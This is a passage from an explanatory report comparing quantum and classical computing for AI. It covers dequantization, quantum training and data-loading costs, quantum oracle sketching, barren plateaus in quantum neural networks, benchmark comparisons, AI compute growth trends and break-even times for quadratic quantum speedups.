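Tang's result concerned recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like from a huge table of customers and products. Such a table is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few underlying tastes explain most of it. A quantum algorithm published in 2016 used this structure to produce a recommendation in time that grows only as a power of log N. Tang's classical algorithm samples a small number of rows and columns, finds the main patterns in that smaller table, and produces recommendations of similar quality, also in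 time that grows as a power of log N.

Researchers call this kind of result dequantization. Tang later extended it to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. The blog post *a setback for quantum machine learning* (2021) notes that the comparison gives the classical program data access similar to QRAM. An ordinary file of unsorted data provides neither this access nor a fast way for a quantum computer to prepare |v⟩.

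Dequantization has limits. The running time of Tang's algorithm rises steeply with the rank of the table and the required precision, so quantum computers may still have a polynomial speedup for recommendations. The method also fails for many sparse matrices of high rank, including those that encode general quantum computations. Aaronson gives another exception, the problem of comparing one random list with the Fourier transform of another. Any classical method needs at least about √N/log N steps, while a quantum computer that can load both lists quickly needs only about log N. An exponential speedup therefore requires that a quantum computer can create the superposition quickly and that a classical computer can't quickly draw similar samples.

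### The case for quantum training

Training a neural network involves repeating the same small adjustments many times. *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues, 2020) uses "holy grail" to mean replacing this whole loop with a quantum algorithm. None of the 20 methods it surveyed did so.

Spiropulu and Neven think it can be done and estimate the saving. A developer usually chooses a number of training examples, n, in proportion to the number of weights. One pass over the data sends n examples through about n weights, which costs n², and t passes cost t·n². They compare this with a quantum algorithm that Alexander Zlokapa, Neven and Seth Lloyd proposed in 2021 for certain wide and deep networks. It turns training into a sparse linear system and solves the system with quantum methods. Loading the data into QRAM takes about n steps, and each later use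 takes about log n, for a total of

n + t·log n

With n = 10¹² and a single pass, the formulas give 10²⁴ steps for classical training and 10¹² for quantum training, a trillionfold reduction. But a loading step and a classical arithmetic step take very different amounts of time. If the quantum computer loads a million items per second, a trillion items take a million seconds, or 11.6 days. The log n term adds only about 40 steps per pass. By the rule of thumb from the first section, classical training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP per pass, which 10,000 AI chips complete in about 17 days.

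| Passes over the data | Classical training on 10,000 chips | Quantum training by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 days | 11.6 days |
| 4 | 69 days | 11.6 days |
| 100 | 4.8 years | 11.6 days |

The advantage is therefore large only if training makes many passes. Developers of large language models usually make one or a few passes over most of their text, and they tend to use many more tokens than weights. In the earlier example of 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, classical training takes the same 17 days, but loading the tokens at a million per second would take 116 days.

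These figures depend heavily on the loading rate. A machine that loaded one item per 30-microsecond logical operation would load 33,000 items per second and take almost a year to load a trillion. A machine that loaded a billion per second would finish in 17 minutes. Spiropulu and Neven also argue that a laboratory could load its data once and then train many models on it, which would spread the loading time across those models.

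Faster loading would leave two larger problems. The formula adds about log n for each use of the data, although every query has to reach all n memory cells. For active QRAM, the total is closer to t·n operations, on hardware that could do a great deal of classical computing. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build a fault-tolerant QRAM with log n queries using an acceptable amount of resources.

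The formula also leaves out the time needed to read out the result. A quantum computer that holds a trained network's trillion weights as a quantum state can't output them in 40 steps. At one weight per measurement and a million measurements per second, readout would take at least another 11.6 days, and far longer for accurate values. One could instead keep the weights in quantum form and run each prediction on the quantum computer. That would give up the main convenience of a trained model, which is that anyone can copy it and run it on ordinary chips.

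### Quantum oracle sketching

In April 2026, researchers at Caltech, Google and elsewhere published a way to load data without QRAM, called quantum oracle sketching (Zhao, Zlokapa, Neven and colleagues, *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*). An oracle here is an operation that lets a quantum algorithm query the data in superposition.

Suppose each of N items has a label, 0 or 1, and the algorithm needs to flip the sign of the amplitude of every item with label 1. The data arrive as a random stream of M labelled items. When an item with label 1 arrives, the computer rotates the phase of that item's amplitude by a small angle, πN/M, and discards the sample. Each item arrives about M/N times, so the rotations for an item with label 1 add up to about π (180 degrees), which flips the sign. With 1,000 items and 100,000 samples, each item arrives about 100 times and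 each rotation is 1.8 degrees.

Chance variation makes some items arrive more often than others, so the total rotations are slightly wrong. For random operations in general, the known error bound is about N²/M, which would require so many samples that any advantage would disappear. In this scheme the rotations for different items act on different amplitudes, and their errors don't build up across items. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error is only about N/M. They extend the method to lists of numbers and sparse matrices, so that solvers in the HHL family can use it.

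To read out the solution, the quantum computer measures many copies of it in randomly chosen ways. An ordinary computer then turns the results into a small classical model that can label new items that have few nonzero features.

The main theorems concern the memory needed for three tasks: estimating a property of the solution to a linear system, sorting items into two classes, and reducing high-dimensional data to its main direction of variation. For a linear system with N unknowns, a quantum computer can solve the task with roughly N samples and a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log N. A classical machine whose memory grows as N^0.99 or more slowly can't solve it with that many samples. If the data keep changing while the property of interest stays fixed, the number of samples such a machine needs grows faster than any power of N.

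These limits don't depend on unproven conjectures, and they hold even if the classical machine has unlimited computing time. The proof builds hard cases in which each useful fact is spread across separate blocks of samples. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, so a machine with little memory gathers information too slowly. Any classical method that works on every allowed dataset must handle these cases, but a method designed for one real dataset doesn't have to.

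Zhao and colleagues illustrated the saving with four public datasets: film reviews from IMDb, gene activity in 68,000 blood cells, posts from 20 internet newsgroups, and chemical compounds that may bind to thrombin, a blood-clotting protein. They compared how much memory each method needs to reach a given accuracy. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Methods that keep the whole dataset needed to store about a million times as many numbers as the quantum method used qubits, and classical methods that process a stream needed to store about 10,000 times as many.

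No quantum computer ran these tests, and simulating circuits of 60 logical qubits was out of reach. Because the quantum method provably converges to the same answer as a standard classical calculation, the team ran that calculation and counted the qubits separately. For classification, the count is

2 log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4

with each logarithm rounded up, where N is the number of items, D the number of features and s the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column. A set of 50,000 reviews with 100,000 different words, none of which appears in more than 10,000 reviews, would need 36 + 14 + 4 = 54 logical qubits. Doubling N and D would add only two or three.

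The memory saved is plentiful at this scale. Sixty million numbers (a million times 60) take up about 240 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Sixty logical qubits with an error rate of 10⁻⁶ would require about 87,000 physical qubits of Willow's quality.

The method doesn't save time compared with a classical machine that has enough memory. Processing the stream takes at least about N steps on either machine, and Zhao and colleagues say that the classical one may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. The quantum computer must also rebuild the oracle from new samples for every query. For Q queries and a total error of ε, the number of samples grows as N × Q²/ε. With a million items, 100 queries and an error of 0.01, that is a trillion samples, ignoring constant factors, so each item would have to pass through the machine about a million times. A classical program with enough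 memory can store the data and reread it instead.

The advantage could matter where data arrive too fast to store, and Zhao and colleagues suggest particle colliders and telescope surveys as examples. AI companies, however, store their training text on disk. The three tasks also involve linear models, which are much simpler than the neural networks behind modern AI.

### The compendium of October 2026

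Kammerlander and colleagues, who work at Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and several universities and institutes, collected problems for which there is good evidence of a more than quadratic quantum speedup. They chose that threshold because quadratic speedups are easy to lose in practice. They divided the problems into those with concrete examples on which a quantum computer should beat the best known classical methods, and those with a promising algorithm but no such examples yet.

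| Field | Examples from the list | Concrete hard examples identified? |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | factoring, discrete logarithms, Pell's equation | yes |
| Patterns hidden in random data | tensor PCA, noisy systems of yes-or-no equations, communities in networks | yes |
| Quantum simulation | the correlators from Google's Quantum Echoes | yes |
| Quantum simulation | lowest energies, response to outside forces | not yet |
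| Linear algebra | linear systems, linear differential equations, vibrations and waves | not yet |
| Optimization | optimal polynomial intersection | yes |
| Optimization | structured exact optimization | not yet |
| Topology | Jones polynomial, a quantity that helps to tell knots apart | not yet |

Neural-network training is not on the list, but machine learning comes up as a possible use of the algorithms for linear systems and differential equations. The entry on linear systems gives a speedup that is at most exponential, under conditions very close to Aaronson's. The computer must load both A and b in time that grows only as a power of log N, so b must be very sparse, highly structured, or produced by another quantum algorithm. The condition on κ is now somewhat looser, because newer solvers depend on an effective condition number that can be much smaller than κ for a particular system.

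The entry on vibrating systems describes a problem that can meet these conditions. A quantum computer can simulate N masses joined by springs using a number of qubits that grows roughly as log N. There is little data to load if a formula gives the masses and spring strengths, but loading them from a database of N separate measurements removes the exponential speedup. For springs that join only neighbours in three-dimensional space, the speedup is a fourth power instead of an exponential, because a disturbance needs time to cross the system. Kammerlander and colleagues estimate that N would probably have to exceed 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for the quantum computer to be much faster. They doubt that anyone needs to simulate an electrical grid with that many parts, but a finely divided model of a wave could be that large.

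The absence of neural-network training from the compendium doesn't prove that a large speedup is impossible. The compendium is selective and covers only running time, so it excludes savings in memory, such as those from quantum oracle sketching, and in communication between computers. It also leaves out quadratic speedups, such as the one from Grover's search, and problems that assume a data-access operation nobody knows how to build efficiently.

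Heuristics, methods that work well in practice without a general guarantee, qualify only if researchers can compare the quantum and classical versions on equal terms. Ordinary neural networks are heuristics, and engineers learned by experiment how well they work. Researchers would also have to show by experiment that quantum circuits with trainable settings work well.

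## Neural networks built from quantum circuits

HHL and similar algorithms need long programs and error-corrected qubits. Quantum neural networks are meant to get useful results from smaller machines. Each is a quantum circuit whose gates have adjustable angles, which a classical computer tunes much as training tunes the weights of an ordinary network. There is no general guarantee that the method will be useful. Its value depends on whether training still works for large circuits and whether the trained circuits can do anything that ordinary models can't.

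### The training loop

Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing*, describe the procedure that most of these methods share:

1. The quantum processor encodes an input, for example by rotating each qubit through an angle proportional to one of the input's numbers.
2. It applies gates with adjustable angles, which are the network's parameters.
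3. It measures the qubits, repeats the circuit many times and averages the results.
4. A classical computer works out the loss, a number for how wrong the output is, and changes the angles to lower it. The cycle then starts again.

One qubit is enough to show this. The processor starts in |0⟩, rotates the qubit by the input x, and then rotates it by the parameter θ. If a measured 0 counts as +1 and a measured 1 as −1, the average output is

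f = cos(x + θ)

Suppose the input 0° should give +1 and the input 180° should give −1. With θ = 60°, the averages are 0.5 and −0.5. Lowering θ to 0° gives the correct outputs.

To find out which way to turn θ, the classical computer needs the slope of f. The parameter-shift rule obtains it by running the same circuit with θ turned a quarter turn each way:

slope = ½ × [f(θ + 90°) − f(θ − 90°)]

For x = 0° and θ = 60°, the two averages are −0.87 and 0.87, so the slope is −0.87 and lowering θ raises the output. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) explains that the rule gives the exact slope for common rotation gates, even though the shift is large. The rule works because the output follows a sine wave as any one angle changes.

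Each run of the processor gives only +1 or −1, so these averages have to be estimated from many runs. The error of an average over M runs is about 1/√M. A thousand runs give an error of about 0.03, and each further digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many runs.

### Why gradients take so many runs

The gradient is the list of slopes for all the parameters. In an ordinary network, a method called backpropagation computes the whole list in one forward pass and one backward pass, storing the intermediate results of the forward pass and reusing them in the backward pass. By the rule of thumb in the first section, the backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

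The parameter-shift rule needs two circuits for every parameter. A million parameters need 2 million circuits, and at 1,000 runs each, one gradient takes 2 billion runs. *Reducing QPU Calls in Variational Quantum Algorithms via Classical Offloading* (2025) assumes 1.48 milliseconds per run, based on how long the best superconducting qubits hold their state. At that speed, one gradient takes 34 days, and 10,000 updates would take more than 900 years. An ordinary network with a million weights needs about 6 million FLOP per training example, which would take the AI chip in the first section 15 nanoseconds.

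Today's processors make too many errors to run a circuit of a million gates, and error correction would slow the gates. In *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (2023), Abbas, King and colleagues assume a fairly fast error-corrected machine with 100 qubits and estimate that computing a gradient for M parameters takes roughly M² milliseconds. The time grows quadratically because the gradient has M slopes, and each requires running a circuit of about M gates. That gives about a day for 10,000 parameters and 32 years for a million, not counting repeated runs.

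Backpropagation fails in quantum circuits because reading a circuit's intermediate state destroys it. Abbas and colleagues prove that if the inputs are unknown quantum states and the machine measures them one copy at a time, no method can match backpropagation's efficiency in general. The proof doesn't cover ordinary data, but no known general method matches that efficiency there either. A comparable classical model, which passes random bits through adjustable steps, can use backpropagation despite its randomness because reading a bit doesn't change it.

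Abbas and colleagues also propose an algorithm that measures many copies of the quantum state gently enough to reuse them. It reduces the number of quantum operations from about M² to about M. But a classical computer has to store a description of the state, and the size of that description grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

A simpler way to save runs is to shift all the parameters together in a random direction, which takes only two circuits. The resulting estimate gets noisier as the number of parameters grows. In *Adaptive directional gradients for parameterised quantum circuits*, Coyle, Raj and colleagues (2026) prove that for bowl-shaped losses, their bound on the total number of runs is the same however many directions each step tries, because trying fewer directions uses fewer runs per step but requires more steps. In simulations with up to 60 qubits and 1,770 parameters,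 however, the random-direction method trained networks on heartbeat recordings and handwritten digits with far fewer runs than the parameter-shift rule.

The gradient is also easier to compute for some special circuits. *Backpropagation scaling in parameterised quantum circuits* (2023) describes circuits made of B blocks of compatible gates, for which running 2B − 1 circuits gives the whole gradient. With 100 blocks, that is 199 circuits, even if the blocks contain a million parameters. However, circuits with this structure can represent fewer functions.

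### Barren plateaus

Even a single slope can be too small to measure. Suppose a circuit rotates each of n qubits by its own angle, and the output is the product of all n measured values. Its average is

f = cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ

The slope for θ₁ is the same product with −sin θ₁ in place of cos θ₁. For random angles, the square of each factor averages ½, so the square of the slope averages 1/2ⁿ and a typical slope is about 1/√(2ⁿ). The error of an average over M runs falls as 1/√M, so telling the slope apart from noise takes roughly 2ⁿ runs. The table uses 22 microseconds per run, the figure from IBM's Nighthawk sampling experiment.

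| Qubits | Typical slope | Runs needed for one slope | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 million | 23 seconds |
| 40 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 280 days |
| 60 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 800,000 years |

McClean, Boixo and colleagues (2018), in *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes*, proved that for a wide class of random circuits, the slope of the output with respect to an adjustable angle is zero on average, and its typical size shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. Their simulations of up to 24 qubits in a line showed the decline even when the output depended on only two of them. The slopes are small because many paths through the circuit contribute to each one with random signs and almost cancel. Researchers had often used random circuits as a neutral starting point for training. With too few runs to measure such small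 slopes, the classical computer adjusts the angles in response to noise, and they wander at random.

Gradients can also vanish in ordinary deep networks, but there they shrink with the number of layers, and a classical computer can still calculate a tiny gradient accurately. One more digit of precision adds little work on a classical computer but takes 100 times as many runs on a quantum processor.

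A plateau can contain steeper regions where good solutions may lie, but Larocca and colleagues note that these regions fill an exponentially small share of all possible settings, so a random start almost never lands in one. A poor choice of input state or measurement can cause a plateau, and so can hardware noise.

### Whether trainable circuits need a quantum computer

In the example above, measuring only the first qubit removes the plateau. The output becomes cos θ₁, whose slope doesn't shrink as qubits are added. But the output no longer depends on the other qubits, and a pocket calculator can compute it.

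Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that classical computers can also simulate most circuits proven to avoid plateaus. For example, in a circuit with 1,000 qubits in a line and five layers of gates between neighbours, only gates within a group of about ten qubits can affect an output that depends on one qubit. A classical computer can discard the rest and track 1,024 amplitudes instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

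More generally, plateaus arise because the output depends on the overlap between two objects in an exponentially large space, which is usually very small. Designers avoid plateaus by choosing circuits whose output depends on a much smaller part of the space. The proof that a circuit has no plateau typically shows which part matters, and a classical program can simulate just that part. For example, Coyle and colleagues' 60-qubit networks never change how many qubits are in state 1. If exactly one qubit is in state 1, the network's state has 60 amplitudes instead of about 10¹⁸.

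Cerezo and colleagues examined eleven types of circuit and training method and found a classical simulation for each, whose running time grows polynomially with the number of qubits. Some simulations first need a quantum computer to measure a complicated input state, but all the training can then run on classical hardware.

The argument rests on these cases and is not a general proof. For five of the eleven types, the simulation works for most random settings but not necessarily for the ones that training reaches. *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks are Effectively Classically Simulable* (2024) examined one popular type, modelled on image-recognition networks, and found that in standard tests training stayed in the region that a classical computer can simulate. Even where a classical simulation exists, it can be slow enough in practice that a quantum computer could still be modestly faster.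 A circuit that starts training near a good solution might also avoid the plateau and yet have no known classical simulation.

In *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models*, Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues (2024) reply that the right test is whether some classical learner, perhaps of an entirely different kind, can do the task equally well, not whether the circuit can be simulated. They prove that there are trainable quantum neural networks that no classical learner can match. An earlier result of this kind, for a design with the adjustable parameters outside the circuit, used the discrete logarithm. Shor's methods solve this problem quickly, and cryptographers believe it is hard for classical computers.

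Cerezo and colleagues also give a counterexample based on cryptography, which they call highly contrived. Both sides therefore agree that exceptions exist, but neither has shown that any exception is useful. Gil-Fuster and colleagues leave practical relevance open, and the review *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) says that circuits built to imitate Shor's algorithm have no practical use in machine learning. The question was still unsettled in November 2026. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) gives a new condition for avoiding plateaus that does not by itself make a circuit easy to simulate. However, classical computers can simulate all of the paper's plateau-free examples, and the paper claims no quantum advantage.

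### Tests against ordinary models

Theory can't settle how well a heuristic works, so researchers also run benchmarks. In *Better than classical?* (2024), Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu reported one of the broadest comparisons. They tested 12 influential quantum models on 160 small datasets, where the task was to sort items into two classes. Classical computers simulated the circuits, which had at most 18 qubits and no noise. The team compared the quantum models with standard classical methods, such as support vector machines and simple neural networks, rather than the most advanced ones available. They searched for good training settings for both the quantum and classical models.

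The classical models did better overall. Almost all the quantum models did particularly badly on the task the team considered easiest, in which a straight boundary separates the two classes. Removing entanglement from a quantum model often left its accuracy unchanged or improved it. A classical computer can simulate the versions without entanglement at any size, so this result counts against quantum effects as the explanation even where the quantum models did well.

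These results look very different from those in the earlier literature. Bowles and colleagues found 55 relevant papers with "quantum machine learning" and "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% reported a quantum model beating a classical one, and only three reported the reverse. Selective reporting could produce such a pattern without any dishonesty. The team simulated this by assuming that classical models score 0.65 on average and quantum models 0.55. If 100 researchers each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best, the published quantum scores average 0.74.

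Easy test data add to the problem. Many quantum studies use MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, but shrink the images to fit a few qubits. At 4 × 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training set. Many studies also test only whether the model can tell two digits apart, and a simple linear method can separate 0 from 1 with almost 100% accuracy.

The benchmark also covered hybrids, which put a quantum circuit inside a classical model. They performed about as well as the classical model alone, which matters for claims about fine-tuning language models with quantum circuits. In such a design, a pretrained language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, a small circuit processes a shortened version of the list, and training adjusts the circuit's angles. The language model supplies most of the ability. A higher score is evidence for the quantum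 part only if the gain disappears when a classical layer of similar size, trained with equal care, replaces the circuit. Even a real gain wouldn't require quantum hardware if the circuit had up to about 30 qubits, because its amplitudes, at most about a billion, would fit in a good laptop's memory.

Simulations of 18 qubits can't show how circuits with many more qubits would perform. Bowles and colleagues conclude that researchers still poorly understand which problems suit these models. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence for an advantage on real-world classical data as limited.

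### Google's generative experiments

Google has run quantum generative models on real hardware with well over 18 qubits. Generative models, such as language and image models, learn from examples to produce new ones like them. In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025), Huang, Broughton and colleagues trained quantum models to generate strings of 0s and 1s and ran them on a superconducting processor with up to 68 qubits.

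The team made synthetic data by choosing the settings of a quantum circuit and generating strings from it, then recovered the settings from the strings to a precision of 0.001. A classical computer did this training efficiently, which avoided the need to compute gradients on a quantum processor. The team needed the quantum processor only to generate new strings. Cerezo and colleagues had identified this combination of classical training and quantum sampling as a promising exception to their argument.

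For comparison, the team trained two kinds of classical model on the same data: transformers, the design behind language models, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Both could learn the pattern at small sizes, but as the size grew, the quantum models did much better on the cross-entropy score (XEB) used in random circuit sampling.

The hardware may not have caused this gain. The quantum model had the same form as the circuit that generated the data, so it only had to find the right settings, while the classical models had to learn the whole pattern. Huang and colleagues do not expect their largest model to be beyond classical simulation, and they say a tensor-network program using the same structure might match it at some sizes.

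The paper estimates that classical computers fall behind at a much larger model, equivalent to a shallow circuit of 34,304 qubits. A deeper circuit on 67 physical qubits can replace it. About a million samples would be enough to learn its settings, and quantum processors could produce them in seconds. The estimated performance is better than the Frontier supercomputer could achieve in about 18,000 years. But the team inferred this performance from an earlier random-circuit experiment and did not train and run a new model of that size.

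A second experiment used 40 qubits to learn a short circuit that could replace a long physics simulation. The team trained the circuit in blocks of four output qubits and then joined them. This avoids barren plateaus and false minima, which are settings that are better than any nearby but far from the best overall. In a simulated test, training the whole circuit at once became exponentially less likely to succeed as qubits were added, while training in blocks kept working. The target was designed to have a simple hidden structure. It involved only 20 qubits, with the other 20 as helpers, so a classical computer can easily handle its million or so amplitudes. Huang and colleagues prove that no efficient classical method can find such shortcuts in general, unless classical computers can efficiently do everything quantum computers can.

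Neither experiment used text, images or other data that people want to model. Huang and colleagues leave open how to reach a useful advantage. They suggest extending the models to ordinary integers and decimals and looking for practical datasets whose patterns suit quantum circuits. They see a stronger case for data that arrive as quantum states, such as signals from quantum sensors.

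## Quantum processors and the growth of AI compute

Nobody has shown that quantum neural networks beat ordinary ones on text or images. A quantum processor could still affect AI by speeding up some of the work that classical chips do now. How much that would matter depends on how fast classical computing for AI is growing, since AI companies can buy more classical chips instead.

### Current trends

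*Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from the independent research institute Epoch AI, shows that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This compute doubles every 5.2 months and has increased about 10,000-fold in total. The largest training run in the summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Newer models have probably passed that figure. A discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outsider's estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for each of two 2026 models, one of them Anthropic's Mythos. The estimate assumes a cluster equivalent to 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, running for three months at 40% of peak speed.

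| Quantity | Growth or level |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× per year (plausible range 4 to 6) |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× per year |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× per year (plausible range 1.36 to 1.66) |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× per year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3× per year |
| Largest known data centre | equal to 1.5 million H100 chips |
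| Power use of the largest data centres | nearly 1 gigawatt |

All of these figures come from Epoch AI except the one for algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of it. Epoch AI estimated that the required compute halves every eight months, or 2.8× a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4×. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 3×, and also found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Estimates depend heavily on what one measures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest model to match each earlier level of ability and arrives at a much higher number.

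Spending is growing just as quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

This pace may not last. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks this contribution could end after 2027. The leading laboratories have also been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI points out that once they use most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on total chip production. The 2.5× in the table may then be a better guide to their growth than the 5×.

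### Which part of the growth quantum hardware could change

Training compute is the money spent on training multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Multiplying the growth rates in the table gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth, although the two series cover somewhat different years. Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and spending accounts for the rest. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to spending. Improved algorithms triple efficiency each year, which, combined with fivefold growth in compute, has the same effect as a fifteenfold annual increase in compute.

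A quantum processor would not give AI companies more money to spend on compute. It is billions of times slower than a GPU at ordinary arithmetic, so it would not give them more operations per dollar either. It might, however, do some tasks in far fewer steps. That would resemble an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, except that developers could use it only on quantum hardware.

Quantum processors could also increase AI compute indirectly. Sevilla and Moreno raise the possibility that quantum simulations of materials might lead to better classical chips. Each dollar would then buy more operations.

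In 2020, Gabor and colleagues listed four things that could happen as AI's demand for computing outgrew the supply. Progress could slow, research could become exponentially more expensive, algorithms could become more efficient, or new kinds of hardware could provide the extra computing. The researchers thought only quantum computing might offer an exponential speedup large enough to keep up with demand. Since then, companies have met the demand by spending more, improving their algorithms and buying better classical chips.

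### Operations per second

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) has the most detailed comparison of arithmetic speed. It compares one Nvidia A100 chip with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per logical gate. The paper favours the quantum computer by assuming, for example, that all its qubits can work at the same time, any two can interact directly, and additions take no time.

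Most of the work in multiplying two 16-bit numbers is multiplying their 10-bit significant digits, which takes 200 Toffoli-type gates. At 10 microseconds per gate, this takes 2 milliseconds. Each multiplier occupies 50 logical qubits, and the factories that supply its magic states need about 424 more. The machine therefore has room for 21 multipliers, which together complete 10,500 multiplications per second.

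| | A100 chip | Imagined quantum computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 | 19 billion |
| 32-bit integer operations per second | 9.75 trillion | 830 | 12 billion |
| Operations on single bits per second | 4,992 trillion | 235,000 | 21 billion |
| Data in or out, gigabits per second | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

The classical column is already out of date. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that AI training increasingly uses, and the largest data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The quantum column describes a machine that nobody has built. Hoefler and colleagues assume 100,000 T gates per second for each sequence of gates, but a quantum computer with Willow's cycle time and Google's measured decoder delay would run about 11,000 per second in sequence, as calculated earlier.

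*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina et al., 2025) estimates an even larger gap between computers of equal price. It estimates that superconducting gates are about 1,000 times slower than a GPU's operations, that error correction makes them another 100 times slower, and that a dollar buys 100 million times more parallel processing on GPUs. Together, these factors make a quantum computer about 10¹³ times slower than GPUs of the same price. The factor of 100 million depends on the price of quantum hardware, which could fall a great deal.

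Useful quantum programs are also expected to need far fewer operations than AI training. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* gives an estimate of 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations for broad practical advantage in fields such as chemistry and materials science. An AI chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 10¹² in a millisecond. Training Grok 4 took 500 trillion times as many operations as the upper estimate.

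A quantum computer is worth using only when each of its operations replaces an enormous number of classical ones. Some physics problems meet this condition. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that a machine with 370,000 physical qubits could simulate the motion of a chain of 100 quantum particles in about two hours, while the classical method would take about 100 years. The input is a short description of the chain, and the amount of classical computation grows very steeply with the length of time simulated.

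### The break-even time for a quadratic speedup

Most quantum speedups that apply to a wide range of AI tasks are quadratic. The first section gave the problem size at which a quadratic speedup begins to make a quantum computer faster than a classical one. The running time at that size is often more informative, and Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) showed how to calculate it in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*.

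Suppose a program searches for the best of many candidates by evaluating them. A quantum computer needs M evaluations and a classical one needs M². If they perform R_q and R_c evaluations per second, their running times are

quantum: M / R_q
classical: M² / R_c

The two are equal when M = R_c / R_q. Putting this value into the quantum running time gives the break-even time:

T = R_c / R_q²

The classical computer is faster on any problem that the quantum computer can finish in less than time T. The quantum speed appears squared because a slow quantum computer needs a larger problem to catch up and also takes longer on each evaluation.

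As an example, let each evaluation take 10,000 operations. An AI chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second completes 10¹¹ evaluations per second. A quantum computer that does 10⁵ Toffoli gates per second completes ten. Then M is 10¹⁰ and

T = 10¹¹ / 10² = 10⁹ seconds

which is about 32 years. Against 100,000 chips, R_c is 100,000 times larger and the break-even time is 3.2 million years.

Even this example overstates the quantum computer's speed, because it counts one Toffoli gate as equal to one operation on the chip. If each operation is a 16-bit multiplication, which takes 200 gates, the quantum computer is 200 times slower and the break-even time is 40,000 times longer, or 1.3 million years against a single chip.

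Evaluations in AI are also much longer than 10,000 operations. With the chip and quantum computer above, each operation in an evaluation adds 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, to the break-even time. Running one token through a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so a quantum search that required such a run for each evaluation would break even after more than 600 million years. Hoefler and colleagues calculated how long an evaluation could be if the quantum computer had to break even within about two weeks. For a quadratic speedup, the limit was 68 single-bit operations, which is less than one 16-bit multiplication requires.

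Babbush and colleagues reached similar conclusions from a design closer to real hardware. They assumed a surface-code machine that takes 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate, and first considered an evaluation of only 100 gates, which they regard as about the shortest that could be useful. The quantum machine breaks even with a single classical processor core after 2.4 hours, but with classical hardware a thousand times faster after 100 days. They also examined simulated annealing, an optimization method that makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter rule for accepting them. For one well-studied problem, the quantum version takes 440 milliseconds per step and the classical version takes 7 nanoseconds. The break-even time is 320 days against one core and 880,000 years against a million cores.

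Adding quantum computers speeds up a search less than adding classical chips does. If 100 quantum computers each search a hundredth of the candidates, each needs a tenth as many steps, so the search finishes ten times sooner, whereas 100 classical chips would finish it 100 times sooner. When both kinds of machine are added, the break-even time depends on the number of chips per quantum computer. A company with as many quantum computers as AI chips would still have the 32-year break-even time in the example.

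Faster quantum hardware helps more. In the simulated-annealing example, making Toffoli gates 100 times faster cuts the break-even time from 880 years to 32 days when the classical hardware is a thousand times faster than one core. Babbush and colleagues say that this speedup would make Toffoli gates about as fast as the easier Clifford gates, and that a further tenfold speedup would probably need a major breakthrough.

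Classical chips will keep improving too. If quantum speed doubled every year while chip performance per dollar grew by 49%, the break-even time would fall by a factor of 4/1.49, or about 2.7, each year. It would then take about 19 years for the break-even time to fall from 3.2 million years to 12 days.

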